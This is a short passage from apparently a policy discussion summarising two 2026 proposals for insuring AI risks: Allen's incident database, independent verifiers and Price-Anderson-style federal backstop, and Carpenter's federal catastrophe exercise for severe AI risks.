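In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Allen (2026) proposes an incident database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a working group of state insurance regulators, licensed independent verifiers, and a federal backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act and introduced in stages. The database would improve estimates of how often ordinary failures happen, and verifiers could check whether a developer's safeguards work as described. Neither would reveal the size of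 the largest possible loss, which the government would need to estimate before it could charge a fair price for the backstop.

Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, wants the federal government to extend its exercise on hypothetical terrorist attacks to severe AI risks. Insurers' answers would show how much of the loss from a given catastrophe they expect to pay for and how much others would have to bear.
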